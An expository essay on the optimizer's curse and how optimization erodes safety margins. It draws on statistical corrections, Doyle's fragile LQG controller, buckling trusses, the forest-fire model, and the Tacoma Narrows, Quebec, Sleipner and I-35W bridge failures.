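Here τ is the standard deviation of the true strengths among such designs, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If both are 10 kN and the prior mean is 200 kN, then w is one half, and an estimate of 215 kN is corrected to 207.5 kN. Smith and Winkler proved that a decision maker who chooses by the corrected estimates should expect no disappointment on average.

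The correction can change which design is chosen, as well as the estimates. Suppose a familiar design has an estimated strength of 210 kN with an error of 5 kN, and a novel one has an estimate of 220 kN with an error of 20 kN. The corrected estimates are 208 kN and 204 kN, so the familiar design is better. An engineer who distrusts a high estimate for an untried design may be roughly applying this correction.

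Wide searches are still useful despite the curse. When true strengths and errors both vary by 10 kN, the best-looking of 1,000 designs is on average about 12 kN stronger than the best-looking of ten. The overestimate of its strength also grows by 12 kN, from 11 to 23. A designer who corrects for the overestimate keeps the real gain without removing steel that the beam needs.

The Bayesian correction depends on a sound prior, and Ben-Haim objects to it by asking where the distributions are supposed to come from. In the example of ten equally strong beams, the true τ is zero, so the right correction would pull every estimate back to 200 kN. A designer who assumed a τ of 10 kN would be left with half of the 15 kN overrating, and one who assumed 20 kN would be left with four-fifths of it. Test records can supply the prior for ordinary beams, but for a shape that no one has built before, someone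 has to decide which earlier shapes resemble it.

Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs no prior. The designer sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. For a single option this robustness is:

robustness = (estimate − requirement) ÷ size of a typical error

If the requirement is 200 kN, the familiar design scores 10 ÷ 5 = 2 and the novel one 20 ÷ 20 = 1. A design that exactly meets the requirement scores zero, however good its estimate. The method selects the design with the largest margin relative to its typical error, but the designer must still know how large that error is.

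Berman and colleagues tested several statistical corrections in simulations and found that none was best in every situation. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly. When the options were nearly equal, it was best to choose an option with part of the data and evaluate it with the rest. The study covered online experiments in which each option's estimate is unbiased. The curse is harder to remove when the errors are systematic.

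*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with the assignment of refugees to cities. Earlier researchers trained models to predict where each person would be most likely to find work, and reported employment gains of 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data that closely resembled the real setting, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still estimated gains of about 60 per cent.

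The models were accurate on data they had not seen and well calibrated: their predicted probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred. Using one model to choose the assignment and a separately trained one to evaluate it did not remove the illusion. Such models pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce, to avoid fitting noise. This causes errors that are small on the historical data, but an optimizer shifts people towards the cases where the errors make the assignment look better. Two models trained in the same way share these errors.

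Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating an assignment method only on people who had already been sent, by chance, where the method would have sent them. This uses real outcomes and needs no predictions for anyone else. The equivalent for a beam is to build the chosen design and load it. After seeing the criticism, one of the earlier teams developed estimates of this kind to establish its gains, so the artificial 60 per cent does not show that real assignments achieve nothing.

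### A bound on every error

A designer who could bound the error for every option would need neither a prior nor a correction. Suppose each estimate is within ε of the truth, and the best option has true value V. Its estimate is then at least V − ε. The program picks the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is also at least V − ε, and its true value is at least V − 2ε. This holds whether the program compares ten options or ten billion.

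If ε, the largest possible error in an estimate, is 10 kN and the best beam holds 220 kN, the program will choose a beam that holds at least 200 kN. Its estimate for that beam can be at most 10 kN too high, so subtracting 10 kN from every estimate gives a safe figure. A fixed margin would then be enough, however powerful the optimizer is.

Such a bound is hard to obtain because it must hold for every option the program might pick. Average accuracy is not enough, as the refugee models show. Normally distributed errors have no maximum. With a standard deviation of 5 kN, the largest of 1,000 errors is about 16 kN on average. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 design in 1,000 has an error above ε, engineers would have to test about 3,000 randomly chosen designs and find no such error. The program might still choose one of the exceptions, because badly overrated designs tend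 to score well.

The tests are also weak evidence about designs unlike those tested, and a powerful search may find many such designs. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they train a system too hard against a learned model of what people want.

### A controller with almost no margin

Even with perfect estimates, an optimizer can choose a fragile design. But many optimal designs lose very little performance under small deviations, just as a small step from the top of a rounded hill loses very little height. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves a result of this kind for automatic controllers. If the designer's model is close enough to the real system, the performance loss grows only with the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

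How close is close enough depends on the system. In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle showed that for one widely used method the tolerance can be as small as one likes. The method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, finds the best controller for a system with linear equations, costs that rise with the square of each deviation, and Gaussian noise. Doyle's example has only two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which drift away from zero unless the controller pushes them back:

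dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller sets the push u, and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The controller can measure only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The objective is to minimize the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q weights deviations relative to the effort of pushing.

The optimal controller estimates x₁ and x₂ from the noisy measurement and pushes back in proportion to its estimates, with strength f = 2 + √(4 + q). It uses each new measurement to correct the estimates, with strength d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

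Now suppose that the motor behind the push is a little stronger than its specification. Engineers call the ratio of its real effect to the assumed effect the gain, and the design assumes a gain of 1. Doyle showed that the system becomes unstable once the gain exceeds:

1 + 1 ÷ (d × f)

With q and σ both at 1, d and f are each about 4.24 and the upper limit is about 1.056. A numerical calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.92. A motor about 6 per cent stronger or 8 per cent weaker than assumed would make the deviations grow without bound. Even with q and σ close to zero, the upper limit rises only to 1.0625. With both at 9,600, d and f are each 100, and an excess of one part in 10,000 is enough to make the system unstable. Increasing these settings makes this controller more sensitive, although engineers had often increased them in the belief that this would reduce sensitivity.

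The controller is still optimal for the problem as stated. Its objective has no term for distance from instability, so the optimization was not required to preserve that distance. When the controller can measure both quantities exactly, the optimal design stays stable if the gain falls by half or rises without limit. The objective in that case has no term for robustness either, and the wide margin is a by-product of the mathematics. An engineer who relied on that margin would lose it by adding a noisy sensor and optimizing again.

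Learning a controller from experience instead of deriving it from equations does not avoid thin margins. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and reward, to a version of Doyle's system that moves in short time steps. The optimal controller for this version fails if the gain rises by 0.07 per cent. The learned controller performed about 8 per cent worse than the optimal one and failed if the gain rose by 1.1 per cent. They warn that a controller trained in simulation could become unstable on a real machine, and that one trained on a particular robot could fail on others of the same type. They obtained wider margins by adding random disturbances to the control signal during training, which somewhat reduced performance.

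Sigurd Skogestad, a chemical engineer, later wrote to Doyle with a puzzle. Industry uses LQG methods almost everywhere, repackaged as "model predictive control", yet engineers rarely mention the missing margins. Skogestad asked whether the problem had disappeared because engineers choose sensible settings, and recalculated the example under different assumptions about the noise. The gain limits were as follows:

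| Design | Lower gain limit | Upper gain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Noise at the control input only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Noise at the control input only, σ = 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| Both quantities measured exactly | 0.47 | none |

In Doyle's example a single disturbance strikes both quantities at once, which Skogestad considers unusual. Moving the disturbance to the control input helps very little on its own. The margin returns only when the designer also assumes far more noise than the original problem contained. Assuming more noise doesn't restore the margin if the disturbance still strikes both quantities. Doyle had suggested in 1978 that fictitious noise might improve robustness.

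Skogestad's calculation therefore makes the example look less typical, but it doesn't show that LQG designs are safe by default. The successful designs are optimal for a deliberately pessimistic description of the world and are no longer optimal for the stated one. A simple industrial controller, tuned by Skogestad's rules without trying to make it optimal, tolerated any increase in gain and a fall to 0.33, although it tolerated less delay in the loop than Doyle's controller did.

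Newer methods choose a controller that performs well across a range of possible models. *Distributionally Robust LQG control under Distributed Uncertainty* (2023) compares two such controllers with the LQG controller in simulations of a pole balanced on a moving base. The LQG controller performed best when the model was exactly right. The robust controller that allowed for uncertainty more selectively lost less performance than the more cautious one, and still worked well when the model and the system differed.

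### Thin structures that buckle together

Structural engineers know of a similar danger from buckling, in which a slender part under compression suddenly bows sideways. In the 1970s Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned that optimizing thin structures can make them fail far below their ideal load if they contain slight imperfections. This happens because of how an optimizer removes material. Suppose one strut in a roof truss would buckle only at 1.5 times the load that buckles the others. Its extra strength does not raise the roof's calculated capacity, so the optimizer thins it, and continues until many struts reach their limits at the same load.

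In an ordinary truss, neighbouring struts with strength to spare can take over some load from one that begins to bow. In the optimized truss, the neighbours are at their limits too. Peek and Triantafyllidis calculate in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* how much strength such a structure loses if its struts are slightly bent or its joints slightly off-centre. The loss grows with the two-thirds power of the size of the flaw. If a bend of 8 millimetres removed 40 per cent of the strength, a bend of 1 millimetre would still remove 10 per cent. Small flaws are thus disproportionately harmful here, whereas small deviations from a smoothly rounded optimum hardly matter.

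Peek and Triantafyllidis report that imperfections can reduce the strength of a cylinder under end-to-end compression by a factor of five or more, and that a lattice dome in Bucharest failed at about 40 per cent of its theoretical buckling load. These cases show that coinciding buckling modes are dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about optimization, because its shape gives a plain cylinder many nearly coinciding modes whether or not anyone optimized it.

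A related sensitivity occurs outside structural engineering in linear programming, a method for planning production, transport and much else. The optimum usually lies at a corner, where several constraints bind at once. For example, a plan that uses all the available steel, labour and time has no slack if one of those amounts was slightly overestimated. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) notes that the optimal solutions of many standard test problems are extremely sensitive to small changes in the data.

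The remedy for structures is to include manufacturing flaws in the optimization. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues optimized an aircraft-style panel, assuming it already had a slight overall bend. They designed the skin to buckle first while the panel as a whole kept a reserve of strength, then tested the design in the laboratory. In *On the influence of design changes on buckling and postbuckling*, Jia (2010) studies changes that make sensitive structures insensitive to flaws.

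### A forest planted for maximum yield

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, used an imaginary forest to argue that this combination of high performance and fragility is common in designed and evolved systems. The forest is a 32-by-32 grid of sites, each holding a tree or standing empty. A single spark is more likely to land in some areas than in others. If it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree after the spark.

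If trees grow at random, the yield rises with their number until most of them form one connected mass, and then a single spark can destroy nearly all of them. An optimizer that adds each new tree where it most improves the expected yield reaches much higher yields, above 0.9, by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Firebreaks take up space that trees could fill, so the optimizer puts most of them where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches of trees where sparks are rare.

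In a flat forest, the best patch size is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so patches are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. Very large fires are therefore uncommon, but much more frequent than they would be if fire sizes followed a bell curve.

The optimized forest copes well with the sparks its designer expected. If the designer misjudged the pattern and sparks fall evenly, large patches burn more often than small ones, in proportion to their size. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire pass from one patch to the next. In a random forest, one extra tree usually makes little difference, because scattered gaps stop fires by accident. The optimizer has filled those gaps wherever the expected sparks did not justify keeping them.

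Carlson and Doyle point to similar patterns in power grids and computer networks, though they acknowledge that the role of design in such systems is hard to measure. They stress that the model is not a guide to forestry. They also note that engineers commonly protect themselves by accepting less than the peak yield, which in the model means planting fewer trees.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) reply in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that maximizing yield is a problem even if the firebreaks are perfect and the spark pattern is exactly right. They compare it to repeatedly betting everything on a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake. After ten rounds, this strategy gives the highest expected winnings, about 6.2 times the original sum, but a 99.4 per cent chance of having lost everything. A gambler who accepts a lower average return can avoid ruin.

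Newman and colleagues therefore replaced the yield with an objective that gives extra weight to large losses. If a fire destroys a share s of the forest, the value of the outcome is:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α ÷ α

With α at 1, this is the ordinary yield, apart from the cost of the firebreaks. Lower values of α mean more risk aversion, and when α is below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. At an α of −3, losing 90 per cent of the trees is about 140 times as bad as losing half. The optimizer responds by dividing the largest patches.

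On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, this protection reduced the average yield only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.900 with α at −3 (about 0.4 per cent) and to 0.888 with α at −5 (about 1.8 per cent). The design eliminated total losses and made other very large fires much rarer. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle accept that an objective with a heavy penalty for large events can cut off the tail of the distribution.

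Newman and colleagues also conjecture that the smaller patches would limit the damage from gaps in the firebreaks or a changed spark pattern. That is plausible, since a fire that spreads between two small patches burns less than one that spreads between two large ones. But the risk-averse optimizer still relies on the same map of spark probabilities, so it has no reason to build a firebreak where the map shows no chance of a spark, however heavily it penalizes large fires.

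### Optimization or the objective?

Optimization itself causes the optimizer's curse, which affects whatever quantity a program maximizes. A program that chose the controller with the largest estimated gain margin would tend to overestimate that controller's margin, so adding robustness to the objective does not remove the effect. The designer has to correct the winning estimate, test the chosen design with fresh evidence, or keep a margin to cover the expected overestimate, which is 15 kN in the ten-beam example. That margin should increase as the search broadens and decrease as the estimates become more accurate, so a more capable optimizer may need a larger or smaller margin.

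The fragility of the controller, the truss and the forest comes mainly from objectives that leave robustness out, not from the search itself. In each case designers can change the objective, continue to optimize and recover much of the lost tolerance. The forest example suggests that the resulting loss in performance may be small, but nobody has shown this in general. Searching the same objective less thoroughly is not a reliable cure. The learned controller stopped short of the optimum, performed 8 per cent worse on that objective, and still could not tolerate a gain 2 per cent above the assumed value.

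Changing the objective restores only the tolerances that somebody thinks to include. A design has no deliberate protection against a cause of failure missing from both the objective and the constraints, as the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge discovered when wind destroyed it in 1940. Spare strength that nobody planned, like the extra 30 kN in the stock beam, can protect against such causes, but an optimizer removes it even if all its estimates are correct.

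## What happened when better theory was used to justify thinner structures?

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge carried a two-lane road over an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) reports that it opened in July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, although its engineers had designed it for winds of 120. They had used a theory that predicts more accurately than the previous one how a long suspension bridge carries traffic, and they had left out the steel that the new calculation showed to be unnecessary, as a program told to minimize cost would have done.

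### What deflection theory got right

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables that run between towers. A cable changes shape easily, so the deck sinks under a heavy vehicle and rises elsewhere. Engineers limit this movement with stiffening trusses, deep steel frameworks along each side of the deck. Until the early twentieth century, they sized the trusses with a method that goes back to the Scottish engineer Rankine. The method treats the cable as if it kept its shape under traffic, so it overestimates the load the truss must carry.

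The Austrian engineer Josef Melan corrected this with deflection theory, in which the cables and the deck carry the traffic together. A cable under tension resists being pulled out of shape, and a tighter cable resists more. A clothes line hung with wet blankets hardly moves when a bird lands on it. At any point along the deck, the bending that the truss must resist is:

M = M₀ − h × y − (H + h) × v

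M₀ is the bending that the traffic would cause if there were no cable. H is the cable's horizontal pull from the bridge's own weight, and h is the extra pull from the traffic. At the point in question, the cable hangs a distance y below its ends and the deck has moved down by v. Rankine's method leaves out the last term. In a long, heavy bridge, H is so large that a small movement cancels most of the bending, leaving little for the truss to resist.

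The New York engineer Leon Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. Trusses then became shallower even as spans grew. Griggs's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* contrasts the Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, the last major bridge designed by the old method, with the Golden Gate Bridge of 1937. The Williamsburg has trusses 40 feet deep, while the Golden Gate has much shallower ones on a far longer span.

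### From 25 feet to 8

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first designed a conventional bridge for the Narrows, with trusses 25 feet deep and an estimated cost of $11 million. According to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, the federal agency that was to pay 45 per cent of the cost made the state hire Moisseiff, who had said his changes would cut the estimate to $7 million. The finished bridge cost $6.4 million.

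Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. With the same steel along its top and bottom edges, a 25-foot truss resists vertical bending about ten times as stiffly as an 8-foot girder. He expected the cables to make up the difference, and so he lengthened the main span and reduced the cables' sag from 260 feet to 232. A cable with a sag f, carrying a weight w per foot over a span L, has a horizontal pull of:

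H = w × L² ÷ 8f

At equal weight, Moisseiff's changes raised this pull by 30 per cent, although his lighter deck cancelled some or all of the gain. The result was more slender than any comparable bridge:

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of truss or girder (feet) | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 | 25 | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx–Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 | 11 | 209 | 31 |
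| Eldridge's design for Tacoma | 2,600 | 25 | 104 | 67 |
| Tacoma Narrows as built | 2,800 | 8 | 350 | 72 |

Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening trusses but, as Griggs recounts, declared full confidence in Moisseiff. They accepted a bridge narrower for its length than any before it because they believed deflection theory had proved that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could swing sideways in the wind without frightening drivers. They thought the span could safely have been even longer. Another reviewer judged the design probably sound but recommended that the state consider a wider bridge.

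### How the bridge fell

The deck began to move in waves while workers were still building it. Cheruku reports waves of four feet in winds of only 3 to 4 miles per hour, although on other days the bridge stayed still in winds up to 35. Drivers came for the ride and named the bridge Galloping Gertie. Engineers added hydraulic dampers and extra cables, with little success. Eldridge told a newspaper there was no danger. The middle of the span could already rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so he believed the design covered a four-foot bounce "with a large factor of safety".

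On the morning of 7 November the deck was again rising and falling in waves, about 37 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock, the two sides of the deck abruptly began to rise and fall in opposition, tilting the roadway by up to 45 degrees one way and then the other about once every five seconds. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) puts the fall of the first 600-foot section at 11:02. Everyone on the bridge had escaped, but a dog left in a car died.

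Wind blowing past an obstacle sheds swirls of air, called vortices, at a regular rate. At 42 miles per hour, this deck shed about one per second, five times the rate at which it was twisting. That mismatch counts against the explanation of the collapse in many physics textbooks, which is resonance, where a force repeats at the rate at which a structure naturally swings, like well-timed pushes on a child's swing.

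Engineers call what happened torsional flutter. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, compare it to a clarinet, in which a player's steady breath becomes a vibration. The deck's own motion turned a steady wind into a repeated push. In a model they describe, a vortex forms at the windward edge each time the deck passes through level, then drifts across it. The low air pressure inside the vortex pulls the deck towards it. In a slow wind, this pull mostly opposes the twisting and reduces it. Above a critical wind speed, the vortex crosses the deck in less than one full cycle of twisting, and the pull adds energy to the motion.

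MIT OpenCourseWare gives the simplest mathematics. If b measures how fast the structure loses energy and a how fast the wind adds it, then after a time t the size of the swings is proportional to:

e^((a − b) × t ÷ 2)

The swings die away in a light wind, when a is smaller than b, but grow once the wind is strong enough to make a larger than b. If the difference is only 0.01 per second, they double in a little over two minutes. Other effects slow the growth as the swings become large, which is presumably why the deck twisted for an hour before it broke. The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula, so a stronger deck would still have twisted, though it might have lasted longer.

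The model also gives the critical wind speed, which is between 3.6 and 4 times the width of the deck divided by the time that one twist takes. For a deck 39 feet wide that twists once in five seconds, the critical speed is about 20 miles per hour. A wider deck has a higher critical speed, and so does a stiffer one, because it twists faster, but this bridge was narrow and flexible. Replacing its solid sides with perforated ones in simulations also raised the critical speed several times over, and Eldridge's open trusses would have let the wind through in much the same way.

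Part of the explanation is still disputed. The bridge had stood in winds above 20 miles per hour without twisting, so something must have set off the motion that morning. The federal investigators thought that a band holding one cable to the deck had slipped. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) proposes instead that the structure itself became unstable, and notes that none of the aerodynamic explanations has won general acceptance.

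### The margin that was left and the one that was gone

The force of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so the 42-mile-per-hour wind in which the bridge fell exerted only about 12 per cent of the steady load that its designers had allowed for at 120 miles per hour. Three engineers investigated for the federal government, among them the bridge designer Othmar Ammann and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. In their conclusions of March 1941, reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, they judged the bridge well designed and well built to resist the static forces that engineers usually considered, and praised its materials and workmanship. They blamed its extreme flexibility, and warned that the usual tests of rigidity under static forces do not necessarily apply to forces that change with the motion.

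The deep trusses of older bridges spread the weight of traffic and kept the deck from waving and twisting in the wind. Deflection theory showed that the cables could largely do the first job, but it did not consider the second. Moisseiff's calculation justified removing trusses that were no longer needed to spread the load, but this also left the deck less able to resist the wind. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* reports that engineers who later studied Eldridge's design said a bridge built to it would still be standing.

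Wind had destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, so the danger was not one of the unknown failure mechanisms that Hansson lists among the reasons for safety factors. John Roebling studied such failures before designing his own bridges, including the Brooklyn Bridge, and fitted diagonal cables to restrain any motion that the wind started. Later designers left these cables out because they considered them redundant. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a history of the earlier accidents. Finch wrote that modern engineers found the bridge's movements new and strange, but "they were not new--they had simply been forgotten".

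The heavy trusses had helped engineers forget the danger of wind. Wind seldom shook these stiff bridges badly, and by 1940 half a century had passed since the last major collapse. The leading designers of the 1930s blamed the old failures on traffic and bad workmanship. When a safety margin prevents accidents, engineers see less evidence of why it is needed. An optimizer that learned only from the bridges of 1890 to 1935 would have found almost no sign that stiffness protected them from the wind.

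### Quebec and Sleipner

Tacoma's designers relied on a sound but incomplete theory. A generation earlier, the engineers of the Quebec Bridge had designed as if they had knowledge that nobody yet had. The bridge was to be a cantilever, in which two arms reach out from piers and support a shorter span between them. Its 1,800-foot span across the St Lawrence River would have been the longest of that type in the world. On 29 August 1907 the half-built structure fell into the river and killed 75 workers.

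According to Griggs's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* (2021), the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, allowed stresses of 21,000 to 24,000 pounds per square inch in the steel, where the usual limit was 16,000. Cooper also lengthened the span from 1,600 feet, but the designers kept using the weight estimated for the shorter one. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* gives the real weight as 325 meganewtons against a calculated 276, an excess of 18 per cent. By the time the error was noticed, much of the steel was already in place. Cooper estimated that it raised the stresses by 7 per cent and judged this acceptable. If a bridge at the usual stress had a safety factor of 2, one at 24,000 pounds per square inch would have a factor of 1.33, and the extra weight would reduce it to about 1.25.

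The parts that failed were compression members, each made of several steel plates joined by a light lattice. In August an inspector measured a bend of three-quarters of an inch in one of them, and little more than a week later it was two and a quarter inches. Some of the engineers insisted that the bend had been there from the start. Investigators later tested one-third-scale copies and found the lattice too weak to make the plates act as one piece. Engineers Ireland reports that before the collapse Cooper had turned down an offer to fund tests, apparently confident that theory was enough.

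The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that the permitted stresses were higher than any in past practice, and that the error in estimating the bridge's weight would alone have been reason to condemn it. The report also concluded that engineers could build a safe bridge of that span, but would have to use considerably more metal than if they understood steel columns better. Cooper had allowed less metal, as if engineers already had that understanding. Some members of the replacement bridge had up to 150 per cent more steel in cross-section.

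The engineers on Sleipner A, a concrete platform for a Norwegian gas field, had adequate theory but made a mistake in applying it. The platform's base was a cluster of tall hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the base during a test in a fjord near Stavanger when a cell wall cracked and the structure sank. Nobody died, but the loss came to about $700 million.

The designers had calculated the forces in the walls by finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small blocks and works out how each pushes on its neighbours. The blocks were too large and badly shaped where the cell walls met, so the calculated shear, the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past another, was 47 per cent too low. As a result, the designers made some walls too thin. The steel reinforcement at the joints was also inadequate. After the accident, engineers repeated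 the analysis more carefully and found that the base should fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65 metres.

This agreement makes Sleipner A the most encouraging of the three cases for a capable optimizer, because a better calculation with the same physics would have caught the error before anyone poured the concrete. The case also shows that a precise-looking result offers little protection. An error of that size would use up nearly all of a safety factor of 2.

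### A failure every thirty years?

In *Structural accidents and their causes*, Sibly and Walker (1977) compared the collapses of the Dee Bridge in England in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and saw a common pattern. In their account, designers spend years stretching a successful new design method to longer or lighter structures, and meanwhile forget what the method assumed and where it stops being valid. Eventually a designer has "simply extended the design method once too often", and a kind of behaviour that used not to matter becomes decisive. Such failures are not simply a matter of engineers forgetting to provide the required strength.

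The Dee Bridge fits this pattern well. It was the longest bridge of its type, which used cast iron braced with wrought iron. The government inspector disliked the type but virtually admitted that he approved the bridge because so many like it seemed to be standing safely. Petroski, in *American Scientist* (2004), adds two steel box-girder bridges, one in Wales and one in Australia, that fell during construction in 1970. With these included, the gaps between the accidents are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, about one professional generation each.

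The regular interval is the weakest part of the theory, and Sibly and Walker acknowledged that it might be coincidence. The Tay Bridge fits the pattern poorly, because none of its spans was longer than others of the time. The president of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. In the early 1990s, Petroski used the pattern to predict a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, but none came. He counted the London Millennium Bridge instead, a footbridge that swayed so much in June 2000 that its owners closed it within days. It never fell, and it reopened after engineers added equipment to control the motion. His prediction is hard to refute if a different type of bridge can fulfill it without collapsing.

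The explanation for the pattern is better supported than the dates. Footbridge designers had not considered the small sideways push of people walking, because it had never mattered in earlier bridges. When the Millennium Bridge began to sway, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance and made it sway more. The engineers had used powerful computers, but nobody had included this force in the calculation.

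### The bridges that stood

All these histories start with a collapse and trace its cause, so they show how refined designs can fail but not how often they do. Four collapses would mean a failure rate of 10 per cent if 40 refined bridges had been built, but 0.1 per cent if 4,000 had. Famous collapses are also not typical. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a survey in which flooding and other effects of water caused 53 per cent of bridge failures, and a more accurate theory of bending has little bearing on those.

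Deflection theory had successes. Ammann used it to leave out almost all the stiffening from the George Washington Bridge in New York, which became the longest suspension bridge in the world in 1931. The bridge stood, and its deck was very heavy and 106 feet wide. Engineers still use the theory, and since 1940 they have supplemented it with effective checks on stability in the wind. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, reports no comparable wind disaster in the six decades after Tacoma. Before 1890, when engineers used older, cruder methods, wind wrecked or damaged ten bridges.

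Counting the bridges still standing, however, would overstate how safe the slender designs were. The Bronx–Whitestone Bridge also moved in the wind, and its engineers had to add devices to restrain it. Models of the Golden Gate Bridge showed a strong tendency to twist. Its owners stiffened the deck in about 1955, but even then Scanlan rated its stability as only marginally acceptable. Neither bridge collapsed, but both had less margin against the wind than their designers believed. A fair test would compare the failures and near-failures of all refined designs with those of conventional bridges of similar age, span and exposure.

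### What a more accurate designer could have known

More accurate figures for traffic and steady wind would not have helped bridges such as Tacoma. Moisseiff was already more accurate about those loads than Eldridge needed to be, and Tacoma's deck would have twisted even if his figures had been perfect.

An optimizer that had read the whole engineering literature would have found the nineteenth-century accidents and a mid-1930s theory of flutter in aircraft wings. It might well have suspected the danger, so Tacoma is poor evidence that capable designers must always be surprised. But it could not have calculated how much stiffness the bridge needed. The equations for a thin wing do not describe airflow around a blunt bridge deck, and a researcher who applied them to Tacoma after the war got the analysis wrong. Scanlan and his students published a workable method, based on measurements of model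 decks, only around 1970.

In 1938 a designer who suspected flutter could therefore either keep the deep trusses or test a model in a wind tunnel. Eldridge's estimate, with the trusses, was $4 million higher than Moisseiff's, and the bridge that fell had cost $6.4 million. If the only loss had been the structure, the trusses would have been worth the extra money only if the cheaper design had more than about a 60 per cent chance of collapsing. That calculation leaves out the ten years that Tacoma then went without a bridge, and the people who might have been on the bridge when it fell. A wind-tunnel model would have cost far less than the trusses, and the models that engineers tested after the collapse did twist.

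Tacoma's designer also had a warning that required no theory of flutter. The bridge's ratio of span to depth was two-thirds higher than that of the year-old Bronx–Whitestone Bridge. The stresses permitted at Quebec were also beyond anything in past practice. An optimizer can measure how far a design lies outside the range of structures that have stood, even if it doesn't know what might go wrong there. Being outside that range is better treated as a reason to test before removing the margin than as a ban, which would also have ruled out the George Washington Bridge. This check would not have helped at Sleipner A, where similar platforms had already succeeded and the fault lay in the calculation.

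## What happens to a margin when conditions change?

A structure can also leave the range of past experience after it opens, as owners add weight, parts rust, traffic grows, and people get used to warnings. Margin erosion is the gradual loss of a margin through such changes, none of which need look like a mistake. Suppose the tenants above the floor beam store 2 per cent more each year. Few people would worry about one year's increase, but in 35 years the expected load grows from 100 kN to 200 kN and the safety factor falls from 2 to 1.

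### The plates in the I-35W bridge

The I-35W bridge carried an eight-lane highway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis. It opened in 1967 and collapsed in evening traffic on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. In *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to gusset plates, the flat steel plates that join the members of a truss. The two main trusses had 112 such joints. At eight of them, the plates were half as thick as they should have been, according to American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse*. UNC Charlotte reports that they were about half an inch thick instead of one inch. The design firm made the error, and nobody who checked the plans caught it.

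Halving the thickness of a plate at least halves what it can carry, so a safety factor of 2 would drop to 1 or less. Yet the bridge stood for 40 years. Some unplanned reserve must have made up the difference, probably because the traffic was lighter than the design assumed and because steel that stretches at one point can pass force to the metal beside it. The owners then added to the load:

| Year | Change | Added weight (pounds) |
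|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Thicker concrete deck | more than 3,000,000 |
| 1998 | New median barrier and railings | 1,130,000 |
| 2007 | Sand, gravel and construction vehicles on the centre span | 578,735 |

The first two changes raised the bridge's own weight by 19.5 per cent. The thicker deck kept road salt away from the reinforcing steel, and the new barrier and railings replaced ones that no longer met safety standards. Meanwhile, daily traffic grew from 60,600 vehicles in 1976 to 141,000 in 2004. Engineers recalculated the bridge's capacity in 1979 and 1995, but they did not usually include gusset plates in such calculations, so they never compared the extra weight with the strength of the plates, which were the part closest to failure.

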